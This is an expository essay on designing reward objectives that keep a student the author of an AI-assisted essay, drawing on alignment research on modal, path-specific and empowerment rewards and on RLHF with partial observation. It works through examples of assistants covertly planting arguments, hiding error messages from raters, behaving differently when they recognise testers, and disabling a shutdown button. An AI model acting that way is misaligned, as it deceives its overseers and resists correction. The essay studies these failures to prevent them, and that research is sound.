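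Designers of AI systems also sometimes care about what could have happened. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot can follow this instruction without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, a term philosophers use for facts about what is possible or necessary. For example, the Eiffel Tower is brown, but it is a modal fact that it could have been another colour.

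Besides the state s and the action a, a *modal reward* depends on the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state:

R◇(s, a, τ)

For example, the robot might get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can no longer reach the start. Skalse and Abate prove two things about such rewards:

- In any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way as the modal reward.
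- No ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward didn't really depend on τ in the first place.

The first result is easy to prove, because a designer who knows τ can calculate and write down the modal reward for every state and action. But for the robot this means listing every state from which it can get back to the start, and the list will be wrong as soon as someone moves a wall. Reinforcement learning is partly meant to avoid needing such detailed knowledge.

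A modal task for the essay assistant might require that the student always remain able to finish the essay without it. The student is part of the assistant's environment, so τ includes how she would react to each hint. The same hint may leave one student plenty to work out and another nothing, so a list of permitted states that is right for one can be wrong for the other.

Skalse and Abate sketch a way to learn some modal tasks. While learning its main task, the agent learns how well it *could* do from each state on side tasks such as returning to the start. Its reward depends on these estimates. They expect this method to work but leave building and testing it to future research.

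However, modal rewards don't distinguish the guarantor from the proofreader. The transition function τ describes how the student and the editor would react to anything the assistant might do, but not what the assistant would choose to do. The two assistants have different policies, but they can face the same τ and produce the same history, in which case they get the same modal reward.

### Scoring a policy instead of a history

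Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. They count one as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Checking each of the 17 against all of them gave 289 comparisons. Four of the 17 matter most here, and each can express everything above it in this list and more:

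- *Reward machines.*
- *Scores on single histories.* A policy's value is the average score of the histories it produces.
- *Scores on lotteries over histories.* A policy's value can depend in any way on the probabilities of the histories it produces. Such a score can express a limit like the school's 5 per cent cap on ghostwriting, which an average of scores can't.
- *Scores on whole policies.* A policy's value can also depend on what the policy would do in situations that never arise.

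The proof that scores on whole policies can distinguish more than scores on histories or on lotteries over histories uses the same idea as Abel and colleagues' counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Those scores must be equal for two such policies, but a score on whole policies can be 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

If the student is certain to write a good draft, the proofreader and the guarantor are in the same position as these two policies. But a real assistant serves many students, some of whom will write poor drafts. Suppose an assistant earns 6 points for a good essay and loses 10 for rewriting a draft. When a draft is poor, the proofreader leaves it alone and earns 0, while the guarantor rewrites it and earns 6 − 10 = −4. If one draft in a hundred is poor and the assistants earn the same on all the others, the guarantor's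 average score is 0.04 lower. So an objective that scores only histories can favour the proofreader, provided that the evaluator notices the rewriting. Students who write good drafts then also get an assistant that would not have taken over if their drafts had been poor.

This makes the impossibility less worrying for training than it first appears. But it still applies to situations that never come up in training, and to any attempt to judge from one essay's history whether that essay depended on the student.

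Subramani and colleagues ask whether going beyond scores on single histories gains us much. Such scores are enough if there are finitely many possible histories, we should judge policies only by the histories they may produce, and our preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Someone who holds the dependence view can accept all of the axioms but rejects the assumption that only the histories matter.

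Optimization is the more practical difficulty. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive objectives are intractable to optimize in general, though they did not study this. Even giving each whole policy a single score can't express certain strict priorities, such as making one event as likely as possible and considering a second event only to break ties.

### Widening the history

The two histories may never have been identical. The assistant's program sits on a server for the whole two weeks, so a complete description of each state would include it. The guarantor's program differs from the proofreader's, so the histories differ too. In symbols, any score J(π, h) on a policy π and a history h is also a score on the wider history (π, h).

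This reply is correct, but accepting it means accepting the dependence view's claim that everything that happened to the student and her essay may not be enough to settle authorship. It also changes what an evaluator has to find out. A complete log of events is no longer ideal, because it covers only the situations that arose, and most of what matters is what the policy would do in the others.

Suppose drafts come in 20 levels of quality, and at each level the assistant either would or would not rewrite the essay. That makes 2²⁰ possible policies, or about a million. Watching the assistant handle one essay reveals what it does at only one level, so 2¹⁹ policies, or about half a million, still fit what was observed.

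Unlike anyone investigating Black, evaluators can copy software, so they could give a copy of the assistant a poor draft and see what it does. In the money example, they could distinguish the flat gift from the guarantee by testing a case where the man earns nothing. The flat gift would still be $250, but the guarantee would pay $1,000,000. This test would not detect an AI that gives $250 to people who earn less than $500,000 and tops everyone else up to $1,000,000. Each test covers only the situation tested, and it is informative only if the copy behaves as the original would have.

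An evaluator may not need to examine the assistant's internal computation, because two proposed criteria concern an AI's policy rather than its reasoning. On the share view, the problem was that the man's success seemed to depend on "the exact algorithm" the AI used. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* suggested a simpler criterion: what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less hard. Another added that the outcome should differ in proportion to the difference in his effort.

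They seem to capture most of what the dependence view needs. If two programs would act identically in every possible situation, anything the man did would turn out the same with either. He might still mind that one had planned his life in detail and the other had not, but he would be objecting to being foreseen or managed, not to his choices having no effect. The internal computation may still be useful evidence, since someone who could read the program might learn the policy without testing every case.

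A designer can also make the policy easier to know. Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful AI might help people by giving their world better rules, which are stable and understandable enough to plan around, and otherwise leaving them alone. Gravity is the same whatever people need, so they learn how it works and build airplanes. One commenter doubted that the rules we would want could be that simple, and thought they might be complicated enough to require intelligence.

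Simple rules are easier to find for an essay. A spelling checker that can't compose a sentence can't be a guarantor, and an evaluator can establish this by examining what the checker can do, without asking what it would have done for a weaker student. But such a checker also can't tell a student that her second paragraph needs more evidence.

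## Objectives that treat causal paths through the person differently

A spelling checker protects the student's authorship because it can do little. A designer who wants a more useful assistant could change which effects of its actions earn reward, rather than limit its abilities. The assistant might get credit for improving the essay's grammar but none for improvements that come from changing the student's mind. Or it might earn extra reward when the student has more influence over the result. Either way, the designer needs a model of what affects what.

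### Incentives in a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams*. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, and the arrows never form a loop. Some variables are *decisions*, which the agent makes, and others are *utilities*, whose expected total the agent tries to maximize. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

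A simple diagram for the essay has two paths from the assistant's action to the grade:

- action → student's thinking → text → grade
- action → text → grade

Planting an argument in the search results works along the longer path, and correcting a comma works along the shorter one.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if influencing X is a means to a better score. To make this precise, Everitt and colleagues imagine that X responds to some other decision d while everything else responds to the agent's actual decision. The incentive exists if this would change the expected utility under every optimal policy:

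E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

Here X_d is the value X would have if the decision were d. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, the incentive can't exist, however strong the effects are, but having a path doesn't guarantee the incentive. The student's thinking lies on such a path, so the assistant may have a reason to steer it.

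Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It might learn to show posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. The system then gets no reward for changing those opinions, but it still has a reason to find posts the user would like.

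It could still change the user's opinions by accident. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) therefore defines a broader *impact incentive*, which also covers influence that is only a side effect.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this kind of redesign into a general method. (Farquhar later led the work on MONA.) The designer chooses a variable Z to protect and a default action ā, such as doing nothing. An action a then gets the score

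U(a, Z_ā)

This is the utility that would result if the agent did a but Z took the value it would have had under ā. Any effect of a through Z therefore adds nothing to the score. For longer tasks, Z stands for the variable's values at all later times, and the designer also has to make an assumption about how the agent will act later.

Ideally, the designer simulates how Z would develop under a policy that people trust and uses the result as the default. If that is too hard, the designer can assume a rule for how Z usually changes, or freeze Z at its present value. All three remove the incentive to control Z, provided the default does not depend on the agent's action. A bad estimate makes the score less accurate, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to change Z.

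The method suits variables that meet three conditions:

- *Subtle:* it is hard to specify a reward for the variable. There may be no acceptable ranking of people's political opinions, for instance.
- *Manipulable:* deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.
- *Stable:* influence that nothing is aiming for is unlikely to do harm.

Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press it in the right places but stays shut if you handle it at random or even use it as a mallet. If the variable isn't stable, removing the agent's incentive to manipulate it doesn't make the agent safe. They know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

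### A person on the path and a drifting audience

In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on the short route. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short route.

A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent, with the person's position as the protected variable, takes the long way and collects 1. It scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing.

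Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent take a random action 10 per cent of the time. Its average reward rose to 1.43 because it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately took the short route. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it also means the agent will gain reward from harm it has caused by accident. They acknowledge that a simple penalty for pushing would also have worked here. The method is for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

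In the second experiment, a group of neural networks recommended articles to ten types of simulated user. Users who liked a recommendation came back more often, and all users grew more interested in the topics they saw. Every few steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. Farquhar and colleagues protected the users' preferences but not their loyalty, since they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

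Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' preferences. The recommendations were about as accurate as before, and loyalty changed at about the same rate. Preferences still drifted because an accurate system keeps showing people what they already like, which in this simulation makes them like it more. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, so users' preferences were not stable, and removing the incentive could only partly prevent the drift.

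### Protecting the student's thinking

For the essay, the obvious variable to protect is the student's own thinking, and the default action is silence. Suppose the grade adds a score for the argument to a score for the language.

| What the assistant does | Argument | Language | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Corrects her grammar | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
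| Plants an argument in her search results | 9 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Asks her a good question | 8 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Replaces her essay with its own | 9 | 4 | 13 | 13 |

The assistant no longer gains anything by planting an argument. As with MONA, this holds even if the teacher never notices the planting. But planting scores the same as silence, so the objective also gives the assistant no reason to leave her room to think.

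The good question also earns no reward, because it works through her thinking, just as the planted argument does, and the diagram has only one arrow for both. A designer could divide her thinking into what she knows and what she wants to argue, and protect only the latter. That would help with simple facts, but many facts about 1914 bear on the argument. Farquhar and colleagues list this problem among the method's difficulties, since it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables.

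Under the path-specific objective, replacing the student's essay keeps its full score, because the new text reaches the teacher without passing through the student's mind. This makes ghostwriting more attractive compared with teaching. A designer would need a separate penalty for ghostwriting, and the evaluator would have to detect it.

The essay that the student hands in contains whatever argument the assistant planted, so the teacher has to estimate the grade of a hypothetical essay with the argument the student would have come up with if the assistant had stayed silent. It would be easier to base the grade on the student's thinking at the start, but the teacher would then be assuming that she learned nothing in two weeks.

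I also doubt that her thinking is stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing influences. A student who is new to a subject and puts most of her questions to one assistant has far fewer competing influences, so even an assistant with no reason to steer her could shape most of her essay.

### What experiments cannot reveal

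For many path-specific scores, a school would still have to rely on guesswork, however many trials it ran in which some students get a certain kind of help and others do not.

Suppose the assistant recommends a book on railways and the student borrows it. The book improves her essay directly, because she can copy figures from it, and it also changes what she thinks about the war. Only the direct effect should count. The score therefore has to be calculated as if she borrowed the book when she gets the figures, but as if she did whatever she would have done without the recommendation when she forms her views. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) calls a variable like her borrowing a *recanting witness*, because it can take one value on one path and a different value on the other.

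They prove that the effect of X on Y along chosen paths is not identifiable, even from every possible experiment, if there is a variable W such that

- a chosen path leads from X to W,
- a chosen path leads from W to Y, and
- an excluded path also leads from W to Y.

If no hidden factor affects two variables in the diagram at once, the effect is identifiable in all other cases.

Their proof uses two models that give the same results in every experiment but different path-specific effects. In the library book example, the same numbers can describe two classes, each made up of three equally large groups of students.

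| Group | Class A borrows the book | Class B borrows the book |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only without a recommendation | with or without one |
| 2 | only with a recommendation | only with a recommendation |
| 3 | only with a recommendation | never |

In both classes, two thirds of students borrow the book if the assistant recommends it, and one third borrow it otherwise. The recommendation changes the behavior of every student in class A but only a third of those in class B. A trial can't distinguish the classes, because each student either gets the recommendation or doesn't.

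Now suppose the figures improve an essay by one point, but only if the student's thinking has also benefited from the book. A student then adds to the path-specific score only if they would borrow the book *both* with and without the recommendation. Class A has no such students, so its average gain is 0, while class B's is a third of a point. If the two benefits added up instead, the classes would get the same score. This fits a remark by Avin and colleagues that path-specific effects can be identifiable in linear models even when there is a recanting witness.

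They illustrate the condition with the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. This effect isn't identifiable, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The corresponding effect for painkillers is identifiable, because in this model the headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

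Farquhar and colleagues find that their objectives have this problem whenever a task lasts more than one step. The agent's current action changes the ordinary state of the world, which affects later rewards both directly and through the protected variable. The designer can still compute the score in a simulator by replaying the same case with a different action, but can't do this with a real student.

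Questions about causal paths may have more tractable versions. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates them so that future randomized trials could answer them. The new answers remain closely tied to answers to the original questions, except when there is a recanting witness. In the essay example, a designer could sometimes remove the witness by having the assistant correct the grammar only after the student has finished, so that the corrections can't affect her thinking about this essay.

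### Rewarding a person's power

To give the assistant a reason to leave the student room, a designer could reward it for her influence over what happens. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of such influence called *empowerment*. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it as

ℰ(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is a sequence of the person's actions from state s, and S′ is the state that results. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose her actions. If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can produce. A student who can produce eight different essays has 3 bits of empowerment. If the assistant would turn anything she wrote into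 the same essay, she has none.

Empowerment depends on what *would* happen, so a helper that never acts can still change it. In the money example, the man has less power over his final sum under the guarantee than under the flat gift.

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment, weighted by c, to the assistant's ordinary reward. In one test, blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre of a grid, and an assistant that didn't know the person's goal could move them. An assistant that tried to infer the goal did best when it had two candidates and one was right, always succeeding in about 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was not among its candidates, it succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, and some failures occurred because it had put a block on top of the goal. The empowerment assistant always succeeded but took 4.8 steps.

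They also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot. People landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that was also rewarded for a rough estimate of empowerment. Participants tended to report more control with the empowerment copilot, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

Later work measures the influence people actually have when they act as they usually do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define *effective empowerment* as

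E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

where aₜ is the person's action at step t and s⁺ is a state at some later time. Under strong assumptions, including that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, they prove that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of success at those goals. In a cooking game with a simulated human partner, their assistant outscored the method of Du and colleagues in all three kitchens. In the most cramped one it scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 5 for the older method.

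In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models that complete code. They reason that a programmer has little influence while typing something predictable, so their assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. For each example, they train it on the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a probability above a threshold.

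Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version that could write at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, and 78 per cent said they preferred the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version, and people accepted 8.08 per cent of them, compared with 6.18 per cent. Its suggestions were about half as long, which may partly explain why people preferred it.

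Ellis and colleagues expect the method to also work for writing. It could finish "Archduke Franz" with "Ferdinand" and stop after "The main cause of the war was". That seems a good way to divide the work, but many students blame the alliance system, so a language model might predict that answer too and supply it, even though that sentence is where the student commits herself to a thesis.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that mutual information has no clear connection to what people can achieve. They start from a large set of possible goals and estimate C_g, the discounted probability that the person would attain goal g if she pursued it. Her power is then

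log₂ Σ C_g²

with the sum running over all the goals. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but they argue that 2 is a natural choice.) Two goals that she can attain for certain give her 1 bit. Four goals with a probability of one half each give her none, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. Reliable options therefore count for more than a long list of doubtful ones.

They use this formula and a way of combining many people's power over time to derive how an AI system would probably behave. It would avoid overwhelming people with options. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, but would eventually obey. It would usually let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because its permanent loss would leave them with less power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested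 these predictions in experiments.

### Power that goes unused

Having power over an outcome is different from having brought it about. Du and colleagues found that a copilot that gave too much weight to empowerment would override the pilot and hover, which prevented any landing. A spacecraft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground, but the pilot wanted to land. Myers and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own method. An assistant should not discourage a couple from having a child just because they could then take fewer kinds of holiday.

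Writing an essay also closes off options, since each paragraph commits the student to one argument. An assistant that optimized only for her options might encourage her to keep starting over. Discounting later power and counting goals such as "hand in an essay on mobilization" would reduce this problem.

Obedience is a more serious problem for authorship. A ghostwriter that produces any essay a person asks for gives her more power over the result than she would have alone. Du and colleagues contrast a robot that clears a blocked hallway with one that carries the person down it, and hope that empowerment will favour clearing the way. But a robot that carries her wherever she points gives her just as much control over where she ends up. An assistant that asks "Are you sure?" and then writes the whole essay may score very well on Heitzig and Potham's measure.

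Empowerment is therefore better suited to protecting a person's control over her life than her achievements. Someone can direct her life well while leaving much of the work to others, as long as they respond to her choices. But a student who wants to have written the essay herself has to use her abilities, and empowerment only measures what she *could* bring about.

Effective empowerment gets closer, because it depends on what the student actually does. But it measures how much her actions vary with the outcome, so it is low for a student who was always going to defend the same thesis, even if she writes every word. Myers and colleagues also assume that the assistant can observe the person's actions, but keystrokes, like the events of a reward machine, are a poor guide to what the student did herself.

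## Can an evaluator infer authorship when help is hidden?

Reward machines, approval of single steps, and objectives based on counterfactuals or causal paths all depend on facts about who did what. The teacher's only evidence is the log, so it matters which other histories could have produced the same log, and how often.

### Two worlds with the same logs

Suppose again that the log leaves out the search results. In the first world, half the students work out a good argument from their reading, and the assistant leaves their search results alone. In the second world, no student could work one out, but the assistant puts a ready-made argument at the top of the results for a random half of them. Those students adopt it and write about it just as the successful students in the first world do, so every possible log is equally common in both worlds.

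Let P₁(ℓ) and P₂(ℓ) be the probabilities of log ℓ in the two worlds, and let f(ℓ) be any score that an evaluator could compute from it. Because P₁(ℓ) = P₂(ℓ) for every ℓ,

Σ f(ℓ)P₁(ℓ) = Σ f(ℓ)P₂(ℓ)

So the average score is the same in both worlds, although every good argument is the student's own in the first and none is in the second. The proof holds for any f, including a panel of historians or a neural network trained on millions of essays. Comparing students doesn't help either if their logs arise independently, because any collection of logs is then also equally likely in both worlds.

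The same reasoning applies to two policies for one class. Suppose the assistant could bring half the class to a good argument either by patient teaching before the log begins or by planting the argument later, and any given log is equally likely either way. The designer deducts points for computing time, 3 per student for teaching and 1 for planting. If the average score is S, the assistant gets S − 3 by teaching and S − 1 by planting, so it will learn to plant. If the deductions were equal, it would be indifferent, because the objective doesn't reward students' own arguments more than planted ones.

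The assistant could earn even more by planting an argument for every student. The share of good essays would then rise, and the teacher might notice. But more capable students could also raise that share, so the teacher would need to know from another source how many good essays to expect.

The teacher may of course have reasons from outside the log to trust the assistant. The log then leaves this trust exactly where it was, as Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove for worlds in which a hidden finite automaton keeps track of the past. Let w and w′ be the prior probabilities of two candidate automata, and let L(h) and L′(h) be the probabilities they give to the observations in history h. If L(h) = L′(h) for every history that the data-gathering policy can produce, then

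wL(h) / w′L′(h) = w / w′

A teacher who starts with even odds between the two worlds will still have even odds after a million essays.

An agent can visit every situation and still face this problem. One of Murjani and Patel's examples is a maze with two actions, waiting and running. In one candidate, the maze stores the first signal, left or right, and repeats it when the agent runs to the end. In the other, a coin flip decides the final signal. In both, waiting produces a signal decided by a coin flip. An agent that always waits reaches both of the maze's memory states, but its data never distinguish the candidates. Waiting once and then running could distinguish them, because "left" followed by "right" is impossible in the first candidate and has a probability of 1/4 in the second.

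Murjani and Patel also give a fast algorithm that either certifies that a policy's data cannot distinguish two candidates or finds the shortest experiment that could. Its results matched a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. The experiment needed to distinguish the two worlds is to take the search results out of the assistant's control. Half of the students would still find an argument in the first world, and none would in the second.

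However, the algorithm needs two exact candidates, and Murjani and Patel don't resolve how to decide the question for an open-ended set. A teacher who suspects hidden help usually can't list all the forms it might take.

### How often was the work necessary?

A less ambitious aim is to estimate how often students' work made the difference. Let X be whether a student worked, Y whether she succeeded, and Y_{x′} whether she would have succeeded if she had not worked. The *probability of necessity* is

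PN = P(Y_{x′} = false | X = true, Y = true)

This is a probabilistic version of the but-for test. It measures how far success depended on the work, but it doesn't measure authorship, because a guarantor who never acts can reduce it to zero. In *Probabilities of Causation*, which dates from 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) worked out exactly how much one can learn about this probability from the data.

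In a hypothetical class of 100 students, 60 visibly worked on their essays, and 45 of them succeeded. The other 40 did not work, and 10 of them succeeded.

If nobody had worked, the 10 successful idlers would still have succeeded, and so might any number of the 60 workers. The total number of successes among the 100 could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 70. PN is 1 if the total is 10, because no worker would have succeeded without working, and 0 if the total is 70, because all of them would have. The log alone is therefore consistent with every value of PN from 0 to 1.

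Suppose an experiment shows that 40 students would succeed if nobody worked. Ten of these are the idlers, so the other 30 are workers who would have succeeded without working. Up to 15 of those 30 could be the students who worked and failed, in which case working hurt them. The rest, between 15 and 30 students, must be among the 45 who worked and succeeded. Work was therefore necessary for only 15 to 30 of those 45. If the experiment had shown a total of 15 instead of 40, work would have been necessary for 40 to 45 of them.

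| Successes if nobody worked | Workers who would succeed anyway | Successful workers who needed the work | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 30 of 60 | 15 to 30 of 45 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| 15 of 100 | 5 of 60 | 40 to 45 of 45 | 0.89 to 1 |

Both rows fit the same log. In the first class, a hidden helper may be rescuing many of the students who do nothing.

Tian and Pearl's general formula is

max(0, [P(y) − P(y_{x′})] / P(x, y)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, [P(y′_{x′}) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y))

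Here x and y stand for work and success, x′ and y′ for their absence, and the subscript x′ means someone has prevented the work. For the first class, the lower bound is (0.55 − 0.40)/0.45 = 1/3 and the upper bound is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.45 = 2/3. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions.

One such assumption is that working never turns a success into a failure. PN then equals the lower bound, which is 1/3 in the first class and 0.89 in the second. Hidden help can make this assumption false. For example, a student may write a mediocre draft, keep it, and fail, even though the assistant would have written a good essay for her if she had done nothing.

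Comparing success rates is also risky. Workers succeeded 75 per cent of the time, three times the idlers' rate of 25 per cent. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone responsible for a harm if exposure more than doubled its risk. This rule is cautious if exposed people are otherwise like everyone else, and it would put PN for the class at 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 or more. But in the first class PN is at most 2/3 and could be 1/3, because the two groups were not alike. Half of that class's workers would have succeeded without working, compared with a quarter of the idlers.

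The teacher may also doubt whether a successful student worked at all. For such cases, *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) recommends multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the supposed cause was present. If PN is 0.5 and the teacher is 80 per cent sure that the student worked, the result is 0.4.

The experiment is hard to run because a school can't easily stop 100 students from working. It could have testers pose as students who do nothing. But an assistant that recognized the testers could leave their essays poor, and the measured total might fall from 40 to 15. The school would conclude that nearly all the students who worked and succeeded had needed to work.

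### Raters who see only part of what happened

People's judgements of logs can also train the assistant. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of records, and a program infers from their choices which behaviour to reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the raters see only part of each history. In their model,

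- a history s produces observations o(s), which may leave things out;
- the rater has a belief B(s′ | o) about which history s′ lies behind the observations;
- the rater usually prefers the record whose expected return is higher under this belief;
- the program wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything.

With enough comparisons, the program learns the *apparent* return

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′)

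where G is the true return and the sum runs over all histories s′. The assistant then learns whatever policy looks best on average.

Suppose half of the students find a good argument alone, which is worth 10, and the others hand in weak essays worth 4. The assistant could plant an argument for each of the others, but a planted argument is worth only 3. A teacher who sees a good argument in the log is 90 per cent sure that it is the student's own, and so values it at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3.

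| Policy | True average | Apparent average | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never plants | 7.00 | 6.65 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Plants when a student finds nothing | 6.50 | 9.30 | 3.15 | 0.35 |

The assistant learns to plant arguments. Making the teacher more suspicious would help only if the teacher came to think that at least six in seven good arguments are planted. Below that level, planting still looks better than a weak essay. A teacher that suspicious would also undervalue the students who found their own arguments.

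Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy has a larger average overestimate and looks better. In *overjustification*, it has a smaller average underestimate but is truly worse. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

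The apparent average minus the true average always equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent average and a lower true average, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

In the example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and hides the error messages, so the rater sees a clean record. In the example of overjustification, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a sceptical rater assumes the agent skipped it, so the agent learns to print long reports that the rater would rather not read. An essay assistant could similarly make the student explain every idea in the chat, which would produce a convincing log but waste her time.

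The program can try to correct for what raters don't see, but some ambiguity can remain even if it knows their beliefs exactly. In the essay example, the program can infer from the teacher's choices that a good argument in the log is worth 9.3 on average. Values of 10 for a found argument and 3 for a planted one fit this average. So do values of 9 and 12, since 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 12 is also 9.3, but then the assistant *should* plant. Lang and colleagues characterize this ambiguity in general and show that it vanishes in some tasks. They also tested the correction in four small simulated cases. It led to the best policy in three of them, whereas ordinary RLHF did so in none. By their own account, one of the three successes was luck, because the feedback had not determined the answer.

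These results rest on the assumption, which favours the evaluator, that what the rater sees depends on the state of the world and that the agent does not write it directly. Lang and colleagues exclude cases such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. The essay assistant belongs with these excluded cases because it writes half of the chat.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) models an assistant that can affect what the person sees. It shows that even an assistant with exactly the person's goals sometimes does best by withholding information, for instance when the person would make more mistakes if they saw everything. A gap in the log is therefore weak evidence of bad motives, but it is just as much of a problem for a teacher trying to establish authorship, whatever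 the motive.

### Contracts for hidden actions

Economists have for decades studied a similar problem, in which an employer wants effort from a worker but can see only the results, which also depend on luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analyses the best contract for this case. Pay has to vary with results to encourage effort, but a worker who dislikes risk then has to bear some. The best contract is therefore strictly worse than one based on observed effort. In one of his examples, a repairman puts in half as much effort when the machine's owner can see only how long the machine keeps running.

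Holmström also proves that any additional information about the worker's action, however imperfect, can improve the contract. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains why with two levels of effort, high and low. The best contract pays according to the ratio

l(x) = (probability of result x under high effort) / (probability of x under low effort)

A result with a ratio above 1 earns a bonus, and one below 1 earns a penalty. An extra signal is worth using exactly when it changes this ratio. For example, if locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much the burglar takes, an insurer should make the customer pay the same amount toward any loss.

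For the essay, even weak clues about hidden help are therefore worth using. But in the two worlds, the ratio is 1 for every log, so no payment rule gives the assistant a reason to prefer the first world.

An AI system that maximizes its expected reward doesn't mind risk, which removes one part of the economic problem. When a worker doesn't mind risk, the employer can charge a fixed fee and let the worker keep everything the work brings in. But this solution works because the employer cares only about the income, which both sides can see, while the teacher also cares about authorship.

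Holmström's later work with Paul Milgrom is closer to the teacher's position. When a job combines a task that is easy to measure with one that is hard to measure, strongly rewarding the easily measured task draws effort away from the other. Some rewards also encourage workers to manipulate the measure, as when managers at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. Holmström's remedy is to weaken the reward.

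Suppose covert help raises an essay's quality by 4 points and uses computing time that lowers the assistant's reward by 1 point. Covert help then increases the reward whenever the weight on quality is above 1/4, so a weight of 0.2 would remove the incentive. The lower weight would also reduce the reward for open, legitimate help, and it would not deter covert help that takes almost no computing time. In the extreme case, where the two tasks compete directly and nobody can measure the second, Holmström finds that the best contract rewards neither. People often still work well for a fixed salary, but an assistant in training learns nothing from a constant reward.

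### When the log is complete

Suppose the school records everything the assistant does, including how it orders the search results. The teacher still has to work out which steps mattered. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in a chain of only four steps.

- Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips with no effect on anything.
- Step 1 retrieves a piece of information, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
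- Step 3 carries out the decision. It copies the value from step 1 with a probability of 0.9 and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the values from steps 1 and 3. An investigator measures a step's effect by rerunning it and looking at how the outcome changes. If the investigator also reruns all later steps with fresh randomness, the useless step 0 appears to have the same effect as the decisive step 1 on every run, because rerunning step 0 also redraws step 1.

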